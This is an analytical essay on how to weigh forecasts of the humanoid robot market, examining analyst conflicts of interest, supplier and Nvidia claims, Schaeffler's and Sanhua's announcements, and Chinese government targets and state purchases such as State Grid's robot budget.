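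In a 2006 study of forecasts and recommendations from 1996 to 2002, Amanda Cowen, Boris Groysberg and Paul Healy found that analysts at firms that underwrote share sales were less optimistic on average than analysts at brokers that did no underwriting. Analysts at the largest underwriters were especially restrained. The researchers concluded that trading commissions explain at least part of analysts' optimism and that a firm's reputation limits it.

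This result is compatible with the earlier ones, because a large bank may employ more careful analysts overall and still favour the companies whose shares it has just sold. For humanoid forecasts, a broker with no underwriting business is therefore not a neutral source, and a famous bank is not necessarily the most biased.

Reforms then weakened the link between research and banking. In 2003 ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle American charges over biased research, and they had to separate analysts from bankers. Ohad Kadan and colleagues found in 2009 that, after the reforms, analysts at underwriting banks were no more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, though they remained reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. In 2017 Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Michael Stegemoller found much less favouritism at the banks in the settlement, but continuing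 favouritism at other banks. The reforms did little about trading commissions, which the 2006 study had identified as a source of optimism.

These rules also have limited reach outside the United States. Du works for Goldman's Chinese securities company and Isayama for its Japanese one. Goldman warns that American rules on contact with the companies analysts cover, and on trading in those companies' shares, may not apply to such analysts. Goldman's own policy, however, forbids analysts to own shares in the area they cover.

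### What the disclosure pages show

Banks have to publish their conflicts of interest, usually in small print at the end of a report. In *Race to Infinite Labor*, William Blair discloses that it expects to receive or intends to seek investment-banking fees from 12 companies within three months. They include Tesla, Nvidia, Amazon and RBC Bearings, a parts maker that the report lists as a possible humanoid supplier. William Blair also trades in the shares of all 12.

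| | Goldman Sachs, October 2023 | William Blair, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares rated "buy" | 48% | 74% |
| Shares rated "sell" | 16% | 1% |
| "Buy" companies that were recent banking clients | 62% | 13% |
| "Sell" companies that were recent banking clients | 44% | 0% |

These figures cover every share that each firm rates, not only robot companies. At both firms, companies with a "buy" rating were more likely to be banking clients. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but so would thriving companies earning good ratings and raising money to expand. William Blair had far fewer banking clients than the other firm but also rated far fewer shares "sell", which fits the 2006 finding that underwriting is not the only source of optimism.

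Du certified that no part of her pay related to the specific views in her report. Goldman also discloses that it pays analysts partly according to firm-wide profits, which include banking revenue. Both statements can be true, because an analyst may receive nothing for a particular forecast and still earn more in a year when robot companies sell many shares. William Blair lists contributions to corporate finance and institutional sales among the factors in analysts' pay.

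Analysts sometimes publish critical views even when their bank has a conflict of interest, and these views deserve more weight than the same bank's headline forecasts. William Blair hoped to win banking business from Tesla, but its analysts, Sparenblek and colleagues, gave the shares only a middling rating. They wrote that Tesla had missed its 2025 Optimus target and that its largest ambitions had grown faster than the number of robots anyone could verify. After a research trip to Shenzhen, Morgan Stanley warned investors about excessive competition and possible overcapacity, CnTechPost reported. Citi has also published the view that humanoids will not displace many specialised robots, which can be faster or stronger at particular jobs.

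Some early forecasts may even prove too low. In 2022, Goldman estimated a market of at least $6 billion in 10 to 15 years. At the average price of just under $30,000 that IDC reported, makers would reach $6 billion by selling about 200,000 robots a year, roughly three to four times their likely total for 2026. When Du and Isayama raised the forecast to $38 billion, they also changed their pessimistic case, from one in which companies might abandon the market by 2028 to a two-year delay in mass production of the most advanced robots. Later shipments have shown they were right that companies would stay in the market, but their new pessimistic case leaves out the possibility that humanoids remain mostly research and entertainment machines.

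### Market-research firms

IDC, Counterpoint Research and Omdia don't arrange share sales or depend on trading commissions, so studies of bank analysts are a poor guide to their forecasts. However, these firms' customers can include robot makers, which are also the main source of their data.

Research firms cannot inspect every factory, so they have to combine what makers tell them with information from suppliers, distributors and public accounts. This gives makers some influence over the estimates. A maker that overstates its shipments may rise in the rankings and then cite its position as independent confirmation. A maker that dislikes its ranking can stop cooperating. Four counts of AgiBot's 2025 shipments agree closely, which could mean that they are all accurate or that they all rely on figures from AgiBot.

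Customers have accused research firms of rewarding those who pay. NetScout, which makes network-monitoring products, sued Gartner, a technology research firm, alleging that Gartner had ranked it lower because it did not buy enough services. Gartner denied this, and in 2020 Connecticut's highest court ruled in its favor because the law protected its rankings as opinion. The case therefore did not settle whether payment affects rankings. No comparable evidence exists for the firms that count humanoids.

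Research firms also have good reasons to count shipments carefully. A parts maker that plans production around a bad shipment figure loses money and may cancel its subscription, and robot makers complain when a competitor's total looks too high. Listed makers eventually publish accounts that outsiders can compare with the estimates. Forecasts face weaker checks, and a report is easier to sell if it predicts fast growth. Counterpoint's very optimistic forecast of industrial use in 2027, for example, would have appealed to the suppliers and factory owners who buy such reports. But Interact Analysis, also a research firm, published the lowest of the 2035 figures.

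Market-research firms are most useful for their counts of robots already shipped, preferably compared across two firms with different methods. Their forecasts need the same checks as a bank's. Some publishers advertise an expensive report with a free headline giving only a market size and a growth rate, and a reader who cannot see the inputs should give those figures very little weight.

### How a scenario becomes a fact

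Most bank reports attach conditions to their largest numbers, and later writers often leave those conditions out. In 2022 Goldman described a "blue-sky" scenario in which the market would reach up to $154 billion by 2035 if makers overcame the obstacles of design, technology and cost. That was about 26 times the $6 billion Goldman considered achievable. Electrek (2022) quoted the conditions, but only after reporting that the firm "estimates" the market "could be worth $154 billion by 2035".

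A forecast's meaning can also change when news outlets repeat it. Morgan Stanley wrote that humanoids might affect jobs with a payroll of about $3 trillion. Robotics and Automation News reported this as $3 trillion of yearly economic activity. But a robot that takes over one in ten of a worker's tasks affects the job without replacing the worker or generating revenue equal to the wage.

Even a single document can give conflicting dates for the same promise. Sparenblek and colleagues include two tables of Musk's promises. One lists his January 2025 plan for roughly 10,000 Optimus robots as applying to 2025, and the other lists it as applying to 2026. Their text confirms that the deadline was 2025 and that Tesla missed it, but a reader who copied only the second table in May 2026 would have thought Tesla still had seven months left.

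Repetition makes the figures look better supported than they are. The consultancy Bain gives a range of $38 billion to more than $200 billion for 2035. The low end matches Goldman's forecast and the high end matches Barclays'. The Shenzhen government's Development and Reform Commission promoted UBTECH's place on Morgan Stanley's list in *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley’s ‘Humanoid 100’ list* (2025). Engineers repeat the numbers too. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (Gaba, Rana and colleagues, 2026) cites "market projections" of 1.3 billion AI-powered robots by 2035 and a humanoid sector worth $38 billion. The first figure matches Citi's forecast for all mobile AI robots, and the second matches Goldman's for humanoids alone. The two forecasts also use different assumptions.

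Zaccone and colleagues used a Morgan Stanley scenario as data in a population model of when robots might outnumber people. They assume 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and take the bank's figure of a billion in 2050 as their "central high-adoption endpoint". For the years between, they multiply the bank's United States scenario by about 16 so that it reaches a billion in 2050. The 8.4 million American robots of 2040, for example, become 134 million worldwide.

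They then fit an equation to the resulting points. A close fit shows that the equation can reproduce Morgan Stanley's scenario but provides no evidence that the scenario will happen. They acknowledge this, calling the result conditional and writing that the points in between are not independent forecasts. They also find that the date when robots would outnumber people depends strongly on the scenario. Their other main result is that robots can increase their own numbers if they help build new ones faster than old ones wear out. That condition depends much less on the billion-robot figure.

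The borrowed path is also out of date. Scaled up in this way, it gives about 640,000 humanoids in use worldwide in 2030. Morgan Stanley now expects shipments in China to grow from 50,000 in 2026 to 446,000 in 2030, which at a steady growth rate would total about 990,000 robots over the five years. The older path is therefore slower than the bank's current forecast for this decade, although both reach a billion robots in 2050. That billion is Morgan Stanley's 2025 assumption, so the paper and the bank count as one source for it.

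## Reading claims by parts and chip suppliers

A billion robots would need many billions of motors, gears and chips, so the companies that sell those parts gain when people believe a forecast of that size. They don't have to guess which robot maker will win. In a press release about its robotics platform, the chip designer Nvidia (2026) named AgiBot, Agility, Figure and Hexagon among the companies building on it. Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, has partnerships with Hexagon, the German startup Neura, a London startup called Humanoid and, as Schaeffler announced in April 2026, the Vietnamese maker VinDynamics. Schaeffler may lose little if one of these companies takes sales from another, and it gains most when the whole field grows.

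Suppliers also get paid when makers build robots, whether or not the robots are useful. Each of the 10,000 to 20,000 robots that Tesla plans to keep for training will need as many motors as one that carries boxes for a customer. A supplier's sales are therefore decent evidence of how many robots are built, but poor evidence of how many are put to productive use.

A third reason is that actuators, the units of motor and gears that move a robot's joints, are cheap only in large numbers. Suppose a production line costs $20 million and each robot needs 20 actuators. The line adds $100 to the cost of each actuator if it supplies 10,000 robots, but $1,000, or $20,000 per robot, if it supplies only 1,000. The supplier can offer the low price only if it expects high volume, robot makers may reach high volume only at the low price, and a bank will lend for the line only if it expects both. A confident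 public forecast helps persuade all of them, and it may come true partly because they believed it. A supplier's optimism is therefore more defensible than an invented order, but it is still not independent evidence of demand.

### Nvidia's market and Nvidia's revenue

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, said in March 2025 that robotics could well be "the largest industry of all". Benzinga's *Nvidia just unveiled a humanoid AI brain which allows robots to think* reports his reasoning that the world would be at least 50 million workers short by the end of the decade, and that employers would probably end up paying robots $50,000 a year instead. Multiplying these figures gives $2.5 trillion a year. Like the banks' wage-based totals, this is not a forecast of sales.

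Later that year, Huang put the opportunity in "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines such as cars and robots, at $50 trillion, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia believes physical AI systems are a $50 trillion market opportunity*. This figure is 20 times larger and covers factories and transport as well as humanoids. In its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia gave the same figure for the combined economic output of the nearly 40 countries that use its AI infrastructure. Huang's $50 trillion makes sense only as the size of the industries that robots might affect.

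Nvidia's accounts show far smaller sums. Its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* reports revenue of $215.9 billion for the year to January 2026. Automotive products brought in $2.3 billion of that, about 1 percent, and the commentary does not list robotics revenue separately. An earlier results release had a section headed "Automotive and Robotics", but it gave a revenue figure only for automotive.

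In May 2026 Nvidia merged its automotive line into a new category, "Edge Computing", along with robotics, PCs, game consoles, workstations and mobile-network equipment. When an analyst asked about the change, Huang said he wanted investors to understand the business better, but the new category made the robotics business harder to understand.

On the same call, Nvidia said that it had earned more than $9 billion from physical AI over the previous 12 months. Little of this can be robot revenue. Nvidia's recalculated table gives the new category a fiscal 2026 total of $22.2 billion, which exactly equals the sum of four old revenue lines. Gaming and professional graphics account for $19.2 billion of that, leaving about $3 billion for automotive and everything else. Most of the $9 billion must therefore come from graphics products or data-centre computers. Data-centre computers are the likelier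 source, because Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reports $8 billion of yearly revenue from computers that the car industry runs on its own premises. If "physical AI" includes those sales, little of the $9 billion is left for robots of any kind.

A rough calculation suggests that humanoids could contribute little to Nvidia's revenue. If all of the 54,000 or so humanoids that makers may ship in 2026 carried a Nvidia computer costing $3,000, a price chosen for illustration, those computers would bring in $162 million. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October was $115.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), so the company takes in $162 million about every three hours.

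Because sales are small today, a bad year for humanoids would barely show in Nvidia's results, so Huang risked little by talking up the market. He could still be right about the distant future, but a forecaster can't derive a number of robots from his statements.

### Schaeffler's thousands of robots

Schaeffler badly needs new markets. *3460 Stellen weg* (Ciupek, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company was cutting another 3,460 jobs in Europe while turning to humanoids, defence and space. The article describes these new markets as uncertain or politically sensitive. Schaeffler aims to earn 10 percent of its revenue from such areas by 2035. It could reach that goal through defence work alone, so the target doesn't imply any particular number of robots.

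Schaeffler's stated plans for humanoids in its own factories have grown quickly. In January 2026 it planned to use several hundred over five years, according to an article on its own site, *Schaeffler and Humanoid enter strategic technology partnership* (Carstens, 2026). In May its partner Humanoid (2026) announced a "binding, phased" agreement to deploy "thousands". Logistics Manager's *Humanoid signs phased deployment agreement with Schaeffler* gives the target as a four-digit number by 2032. *Schaeffler Eyes 1,000+ Humanoid Robots Across Global Factories by 2032* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts it at more than 1,000, and *Schaeffler Aktie* (2026), an article for investors, puts it at up to 2,000.

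The first phase is much smaller. It covers two German sites until June 2027, with robots moving boxes at one and undergoing joint tests at the other, according to Emirates 24|7's *Humanoid signs major deal to deploy wheeled robots at Schaeffler factories*. A phased contract can commit the buyer only to the first stage and make the rest depend on results, so a "binding" deal may not oblige Schaeffler to take thousands of robots. In December, *Schaeffler Aktie* reported that the company had not yet confirmed that the first robots had arrived.

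Schaeffler's other partnerships make the total harder to work out. It plans to use at least 1,000 of Hexagon's robots. Industrial Production's *Partnership for humanoid robotics* reports that its deal with Neura came with a plan for a "mid-four-digit number" of humanoids by 2035. If that means 5,000 Neura robots, the plans for Humanoid, Hexagon and Neura add up to about 8,000. If it means all humanoids in Schaeffler's factories, the 5,000 already includes the robots from Humanoid and Hexagon.

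The largest number, 100,000 robots, came from Forbes rather than from Humanoid. Schaeffler will supply more than half of the joint actuators for Humanoid's wheeled robots through 2031, and the partners expect this to reach a seven-digit number. humanoid.guide's *Humanoid expands Schaeffler humanoid deployment to 1,000 robots* explains how Forbes converted actuators into robots. If each robot has about 20 actuators and Schaeffler supplies half of them, a million actuators would be enough for 1,000,000 ÷ 0.5 ÷ 20 = 100,000 robots. The site rightly calls this an estimate, not a stated target. If Schaeffler supplied every actuator, the same million would be enough for only 50,000 robots. Schaeffler's own factories would take at most 2,000 robots under the agreement, so in either case nearly all the robots would have to go to other customers.

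### The order that Sanhua denied

On 15 October 2025, online reports claimed that Tesla had ordered $685 million of actuators for its Optimus robot from Sanhua, a Chinese maker of refrigeration and car parts. Sanhua's Hong Kong shares rose 13 percent that day and its Shenzhen shares rose by the daily limit of 10 percent, according to Bamboo Works' *Sanhua denies massive Tesla order rumors after stock surges*. Nvidia's shares, by contrast, fell 2.5 percent during Huang's "largest industry" speech. Traders have more to act on when they hear of a specific order for a smaller company than when they hear a remark about the distant future.

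Observers soon converted the order's value into a number of robots. Briefly's *China reports hint at Tesla potentially finalizing Optimus V3 design* repeats an estimate that the order would cover about 180,000 robots, at roughly $3,800 of actuators each. That many robots is more than three times Musk's own target for 2026, so readers had good reason to doubt the rumour before Sanhua replied.

Sanhua denied the order within a day. Its statement, summarised in FilingReader's *Sanhua Intelligent Controls denies rumors of major robot order* (2025), also said that the company had no important undisclosed news. The rumour kept circulating. The next morning, a metals news site published *Sanhua Intelligent Control Lands Over 5 Billion Yuan Tesla Humanoid Robot Order* (2025), although the article noted that Sanhua had declined to comment and had never confirmed supplying Optimus. Chen and Yin, in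 *Sanhua's Tesla order rumor fuels China's robot frenzy, tests industrial reality*, later gave the rumoured sum as 50 billion yuan. This was probably a slip, but at the same cost per robot it would imply 1.8 million robots. They also found that Sanhua's shares had eased but remained well above their September level. This doesn't prove that investors still believed the rumour, since other robot news may explain the price.

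Nobody has shown who started it, but anyone who held the shares could gain. The company's denial cost its shareholders money, so it is more credible than an announcement of an order would have been.

Chinese exchange rules help bring out such corrections. When a share price moves abnormally, the company has to check for undisclosed news and publish what it finds. The exchange can also write to a company that advertises a link to a fashionable technology and ask what the link is worth. The most useful figure in any reply is the share of revenue that comes from humanoids, because a company can truthfully say that it has sent samples to robot makers while earning almost nothing from them. Sanhua's Hong Kong statement was voluntary, according to TipRanks' *Sanhua Clarifies Market Rumors on Robotics Orders*. Other suppliers may let a helpful rumour stand, so the lack of a denial doesn't confirm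 it.

### One robot in several announcements

Bosch plans to start building Humanoid's robots in the Black Forest in 2027, and Schaeffler will be among the first customers, according to *Bosch startet 2027 Produktion von Robotern im Schwarzwald* (2026). A single robot from that factory could be reported in at least four places.

| Company | What it can report |
|---|---|
| Humanoid | One robot deployed |
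| Bosch | One robot built |
| Schaeffler, as a customer | One robot at work in its factories |
| Schaeffler, as a supplier | About 20 actuators sold |

All four statements would be true, but a reader who converts the number of actuators into robots and then adds everything up would count one robot as four. Treating the statements as four independent signs of demand is a subtler version of the same error.

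The same money can also be counted more than once. Suppose a robot sells for $30,000 and contains $12,000 of actuators, which in turn contain $4,000 of gears. The three companies that make these products report combined sales of $46,000, but the customer has spent only $30,000. An analyst who wants the size of the robot market should count only the final sale, or only the value each company adds to the parts it buys.

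Parts suppliers can collectively announce capacity for more robots than their customers plan to make. If Northmoor plans to make 10,000 robots and asks three actuator makers for quotes, each may announce enough capacity for all 10,000. Together they appear to expect 30,000 robots, although two of them will win no business. Robot makers' targets can overlap in a similar way, because rivals often plan to win the same customers. A supplier that adds up the targets of everyone it sells to will expect more robots than the market can absorb, even if it doesn't exaggerate those targets itself.

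### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Schaeffler and Bosch are also investors in Humanoid. Suppose a supplier invests $10 million in a startup, which spends $6 million of it on the supplier's actuators. The supplier then pays the startup $4 million to use its robots. The supplier reports $6 million of sales and the startup reports $4 million, yet no outside customer has spent anything. The supplier may also lose money on its shares in the startup if it admits that the robots work badly.

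Nvidia has faced this criticism over data centres. In August 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, acknowledged that some people would call its support for AI companies "circular financing". She answered that those companies had strong demand from their own customers, and that Nvidia could redeploy the hardware if one failed. The second argument is weaker for robot parts, because an actuator designed for one robot's elbow may not fit any other robot.

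A deal is still some evidence despite these ties. Schaeffler has boxes to move in its factories, and its staff will see how often the robots fail. If it pays for many more robots after June 2027, that will be better evidence than the original announcement. However, Schaeffler will pay for the robots as a service that includes maintenance and support, so it risks less than a company that buys robots outright.

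### When the supplier's own money is at risk

A supplier that has paid for tooling, the machines and moulds needed to make a particular part, will lose money if the robots aren't built. Its spending is therefore better evidence of the demand it expects than its public statements. If the $20 million line from the earlier example earns $50 on each actuator before the cost of the line, it breaks even after 400,000 actuators, or 20,000 robots. A supplier that builds the line without a guaranteed buyer presumably expects to supply at least that many robots over the line's life. If the supplier talks about 100,000 robots, its spending supports only the first 20,000.

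The supplier breaks even at only 10,000 robots if a government pays half the cost. If the robot maker pays for the tooling, the supplier's announcement adds little evidence beyond the maker's own spending. The supplier also risks less if the line can make parts for other machines. Schaeffler says its robot gearboxes draw on its existing product families, which is sensible engineering but may also leave it with less to lose.

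A volume contract is strong evidence if the buyer must pay for a minimum quantity whether or not it takes the parts. At 20 actuators per robot, a minimum of 200,000 actuators supports a claim of 10,000 robots, even if the press release mentions "up to" a million actuators. The evidence is weaker if the buyer couldn't afford to pay for parts it doesn't take, as might be the case for a startup with little cash.

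Nvidia shows the difference between the two kinds of claim. Tom's Hardware reports that by October 2026 the company had committed $390 billion to supplies and manufacturing capacity, with the latest increase mainly for memory chips. Most of that commitment is for data centres, where Nvidia's customers are already buying. Huang's $50 trillion figure for physical AI came with no comparable commitment.

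A supplier that spends its own money on tooling shows that it believes the demand forecast, but it can still lose that money if the forecast is wrong. Several suppliers that trust the same forecast can all build too much at once. Only sales to customers outside the group of investors and partners show whether the forecast was right.

Sanhua's rumoured order and Nvidia's market figures should add no robots to a forecast. Bosch's plan is good evidence that production will start in 2027, but the company declined to say how many robots it would build. Schaeffler's first phase should count as a trial at two sites, and the thousands of robots planned for later should count as a target until Schaeffler pays for a second phase.

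## Reading government targets and state orders

A company such as Schaeffler eventually has to justify its robots to shareholders. A government can buy robots for other reasons, and its purchases can help meet a target it set itself.

A government target is meant to make people do more than they otherwise would, so it can succeed even if it is a poor forecast. Suppose makers would deploy 6,000 robots next year with no target, 7,000 with a target of 7,000, and 8,000 with a target of 10,000. The target of 10,000 is the best policy, even though makers miss it by 2,000 and would meet the lower one exactly. China's leaders have used targets this way before. *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that during the Asian financial crisis of 1998, the central government set a growth target of 8 percent that many people thought virtually impossible. The government wanted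 local officials to know how badly it needed growth.

### What the official plans promise

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published its main guidance on humanoids, *人形机器人创新发展指导意见*, in November 2023. It called for 批量生产, literally "batch production", by 2025, along with two or three companies of global influence and two or three industrial clusters. By 2027 the industry was to become an important new engine of economic growth. The ministry gave no number of robots for either year. Dang, in the South China Morning Post, translated the 2025 goal as "mass production", which suggests far more robots than "batch production" does. Chinese makers shipped about 17,000 humanoids in 2025 by IDC's count, which meets the goal on either reading, but a few hundred would also have counted as batch production.

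The ministry also urged local governments to write their own policies, and CGTN reported at the time that some already had. The Beijing municipal government's draft plan, *北京市机器人产业创新发展行动方案（2023—2025年）*, set a revenue goal for the city's robot industry. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市促进智能机器人产业高质量创新发展行动方案（2023-2025 年）* (2023) followed in October. In 2025, Beijing added a goal measured in number of robots.

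| Plan | Goal | Deadline | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT, 2023 | "Batch production" | 2025 | Humanoids |
| Beijing draft, 2023 | Over 30 billion yuan of revenue | 2025 | Robots of every kind |
| Shanghai, 2023 | 100 billion yuan of output | 2025 | Robots and related industries |
| Beijing, 2025 | Over 10,000 robots | 2027 | Robots with "embodied intelligence", humanoid or not |
| MIIT and the state-assets commission, 2026 | "Ten-thousand-unit-scale deployment capacity" | 2026 | Humanoids and other robots with "embodied intelligence" |

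"Embodied intelligence" is the usual Chinese term for AI that controls a machine in the physical world. The revenue goals are a poor guide to humanoid sales. At IDC's average prices, all the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025 were worth less than 5 billion yuan, a sixth of what Beijing alone hoped to earn from robots that year.

The 2026 goal comes from a joint campaign by MIIT and the commission that supervises China's central state-owned companies. The table quotes China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*, and "deployment capacity" could mean being able to deploy 10,000 robots without having done so. Other reports state the goal as a number of robots at work. Tang (2026), in *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence*, describes a "commercial rollout of 10,000 humanoid robots", and China Economic Review's *China targets 10,000 commercially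 deployed humanoid robots by end-2026* gives a figure of more than 10,000 in commercial use. The campaign's official planning form also has boxes for four-legged robots and other types, so a total compiled from these forms could include robot dogs.

Under the campaign's minimum quotas, ten provinces and cities must each select at least 20 workplaces, and each participating central state company must select at least ten. The example on the form is a battery factory that will deploy ten robots to plug in test cables. At ten robots per workplace, the 200 workplaces in the provinces and cities would take 2,000 robots. Reaching 10,000 would require another 800 workplaces, or 80 central companies at the minimum of ten each. That is possible, but it would involve most of the central state companies in China.

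### How targets grow on the way down

Chinese targets often rise as they pass from the central government to provinces and cities. Li and colleagues (2019) documented this for economic growth. In the five-year plans that began between 1986 and 2016, provincial targets were typically 10 to 30 percent higher than the central one. Between 2004 and 2015, cities' annual targets were generally 2 to 3 percentage points above those of their provinces. If the central government aimed for 7.5 percent growth, a province might aim for 10 percent and a city for 12.5 percent.

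Their explanation is that officials compete for promotion, and that a higher target from above tells them growth will count for more. If the pressure is too great, however, some will stop trying. In the textbook version of such a contest, an official's chance of promotion is

*xʳ* ÷ (the sum of every contestant's *xʳ*)

where *x* is the official's effort and *r* measures how strongly promotion depends on it. With *n* equal contestants, each has a 1/*n* chance and puts in effort worth *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*² of the prize. Competing is worthwhile only if *r* is no more than *n*/(*n* − 1). That limit is about 1.03 for the leaders of 31 provinces and 1.11 for the leaders of ten cities within a province. City leaders have fewer rivals and better odds, so their superiors can push them harder before they give up.

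Provinces with fewer cities set higher targets, an important pattern that fits this account. Li and colleagues also considered whether local officials raise targets to show loyalty or to attract support from higher levels of government, and found that neither explanation matched all the patterns.

Places with higher growth targets did grow faster. For provinces, this held even when the researchers used electricity consumption instead of official growth figures. In a later paper, the economist Kefan Chen estimated that more than 80 percent of the measured effect of growth targets was real economic activity, though he could not rule out some manipulation of the data.

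Nobody has tested whether robot targets grow in the same way. Cities that published plans before the ministry did were not amplifying its number, though they may have wanted to attract its money. But if provinces raised a national target of 10,000 robots by 20 percent and cities raised theirs by another 25 percent, the city targets would add up to 10,000 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 15,000. That 50 percent overstatement is much smaller than the error from mistaking revenue from all robots for revenue from humanoids. The overstatement could be larger if several cities each plan for the same company to build its factory there.

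### How a target produces its own evidence

Officials who set a target can also help meet it. The 2023 guidance called for state investment funds, help for leading companies to list on the stock market, and robot competitions. Under measures issued in February 2026, Shanghai's Minhang district offers companies up to 30 percent of the cost of developing core parts, capped at 30 million yuan. It also supports companies that buy and use robots, but only if the seller is not an affiliate.

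Public institutions buy robots too. In a tender for three sets of humanoid teaching equipment, Tsinghua University partly justified the purchase by citing the ministry's guidance. The university said students would use the robots in competitions, which the guidance also encouraged. In August 2026, one competition in Beijing drew 2,056 robots, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

The largest new group of buyers may be training centres, where people guide robots through tasks to record data for AI models. *具身智能训练场研究报告 (2026 年)* (2026), led by CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, counted more than 70 centres open by the end of June 2026 and another 46 under construction or planned. Most centres that disclosed their robot numbers had around 100, and the robots were usually their largest expense. Some centres belong to companies such as AgiBot and JD.com, while governments provide land,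 money or political backing for others. Local officials also see a centre as a way to attract robot companies to their city.

State purchases make total shipments a poor test of private demand. Suppose a country's target is 10,000 robots. It can meet that target if private customers buy 4,000 and public bodies buy 6,000, or if private customers buy only 1,000 and public bodies buy 9,000. A forecaster who sees only the total can't tell these cases apart, and will be badly wrong about later years if the public money runs out.

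The training centres may not pay for themselves. CAICT estimates that a centre costing 50 million yuan and producing 100,000 hours of data a year would need more than three years to recover its investment, even if it sold all the data. The report says many centres repeat the same easy tasks, such as folding towels, and that some may struggle to stay open. These admissions are credible because two contributors to the report, the robot makers AgiBot and Galbot, would benefit from more centres.

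### State Grid's 6.8 billion yuan

In April 2026 the Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported that State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of China's power network, planned to spend 6.8 billion yuan on about 8,500 robots that year. *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, by Li Jiaqi, gives the breakdown.

| Item | Robots | Budget (yuan) | Budget per robot (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
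| Four-legged inspection robots | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 |
| Dual-arm robots | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 |
| Humanoids | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5 million |
| Research and training | – | 1 billion | – |

Humanoids are 6 percent of the robots and 37 percent of the money. Counting the dual-arm machines as humanoids would raise the number to 3,500, or 41 percent of the robots. Unitree leaves such models out of its humanoid count.

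The budget for each humanoid is about $730,000, roughly 25 times the average price that IDC reported for the first half of 2026. State Grid wants them to work on live power lines, so they may need costly insulation and custom parts. But official estimates in the same article say a robot saves 500,000 to 800,000 yuan a year and pays for itself in two to three years. With the same savings, a 5 million yuan humanoid would take six to ten years to pay for itself, so the business case is much better for the cheaper robots.

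None of this is yet a binding order. Jiemian's article cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, while Yang, in *China plans to invest billions on a robot army to run*, attributes the plan to an internal company document that Jiemian had seen. Caixin's *Business Brief (April 27)* (2026) also says that State Grid "plans to invest" the money. The company intended to buy in stages, with pilot orders in the first quarter, large purchases in the third and more in the fourth, which would let it stop if the pilots went badly. A forecaster should count only the robots in contracts that State Grid has awarded.

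State Grid has bought robots before. In 2023 it signed a 1 billion yuan framework deal with Deep Robotics, which makes four-legged machines, to cover more than 1,000 substations. Li Jiaqi reports more than 600 deployment projects by 2025, though it is unclear how many robots these involved or whether all of them came from that deal.

Even if State Grid buys all 500 humanoids, they would add only about 1 percent to the 54,000 or so that makers may ship in 2026. They would add far more to revenue, because State Grid's humanoid budget is about $370 million, almost a quarter of the $1.6 billion that 54,000 humanoids would bring in at $30,000 each. An analyst who estimated shipments by dividing total revenue by $30,000 would therefore overcount by thousands of robots.

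The English version of Jiemian's article also converts 6.8 billion yuan to $9.4 billion instead of about $1 billion, so anyone who copied the dollar amount overstated the plan more than ninefold.

### How much Chinese demand is public

No source gives the public share of Chinese humanoid purchases, but a rough estimate is possible. IDC counted about 43,000 shipments worldwide from January 2025 to June 2026. If slightly more than three-quarters of these went to Chinese customers, they received about 33,000. Seventy training centres with 100 robots each would hold 7,000, about a fifth of that total. The centres' public purchases were probably lower, because companies own some of the centres, some of the robots are not humanoids, and some arrived before 2025. If half of the 7,000 were publicly funded humanoids from that period, their share would be about a tenth.

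Universities, state-owned factories, museums and tourist sites add to this. IDC assigned 69 percent of shipments to laboratories, classrooms, stages and government data centres. Many of these went to private buyers and some to state-owned companies. Morgan Stanley found that state-owned enterprises placed many of China's 2025 orders, which also suggests a state share well above a tenth.

A reasonable working estimate is that public bodies and state-owned companies together account for a quarter to a half of purchases, but this is a judgement and the true share could lie outside that range. The estimate excludes subsidies to private buyers, which Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* lists among the common supports for the small trials that Interact Analysis found.

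A state-owned buyer can still have real work for a robot. State Grid would have to inspect its substations even if it were privately owned, and a robot that does the job well is in productive deployment. Public ownership of the buyer is a reason to check what the robot does, but isn't enough to exclude the robot from the count.

### When the state warns of a bubble

Governments sometimes discourage larger numbers. On 27 November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, warned of a possible bubble in humanoids. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that more than 150 companies were making very similar robots and that China had to stop those robots from flooding the market and crowding out real research, according to Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025).

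The warning is strong evidence because the agency had reason to celebrate the industry, which the Communist Party had just named as one of six new drivers of growth. National planners also have different incentives from city officials, because a city gains jobs and prestige from its own robot company while the whole country pays for 150 companies doing the same work. The planners have already seen overinvestment in bicycle sharing and semiconductors end with many smaller companies failing.

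But the agency did not withdraw any target or cut support. At the same briefing, Li Chao promised faster research and more training and testing facilities, which buy robots. UBTECH's shares rose more than 4 percent the next day, perhaps because investors expected it to survive a shake-out. Seven months later, MIIT and the state-assets commission launched their campaign to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000. The reported tightening of listing rules for humanoid companies would, if confirmed, be a firmer restraint.

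### The case for buying robots early

Supporters of industrial policy can point to solar panels and electric cars. Subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere created demand for solar panels before they could compete on price, and manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply. Panel prices fell by roughly 90 percent during the 2010s. China ended its national purchase subsidy for electric cars after 2022 but kept a tax break, and sales kept growing. Anyone who dismissed the early sales as artificial would have missed two major industrial changes. Xinhua reports that Morgan Stanley sees China's humanoid industry today as similar to the country's electric-car industry a decade ago.

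The argument relies on a learning curve, in which cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. Solar panel costs have fallen around 20 percent per doubling. If humanoids followed the same curve, four doublings of total production, from 100,000 to 1.6 million, would cut the cost of a $30,000 robot to about $12,300 (30,000 × 0.8⁴).

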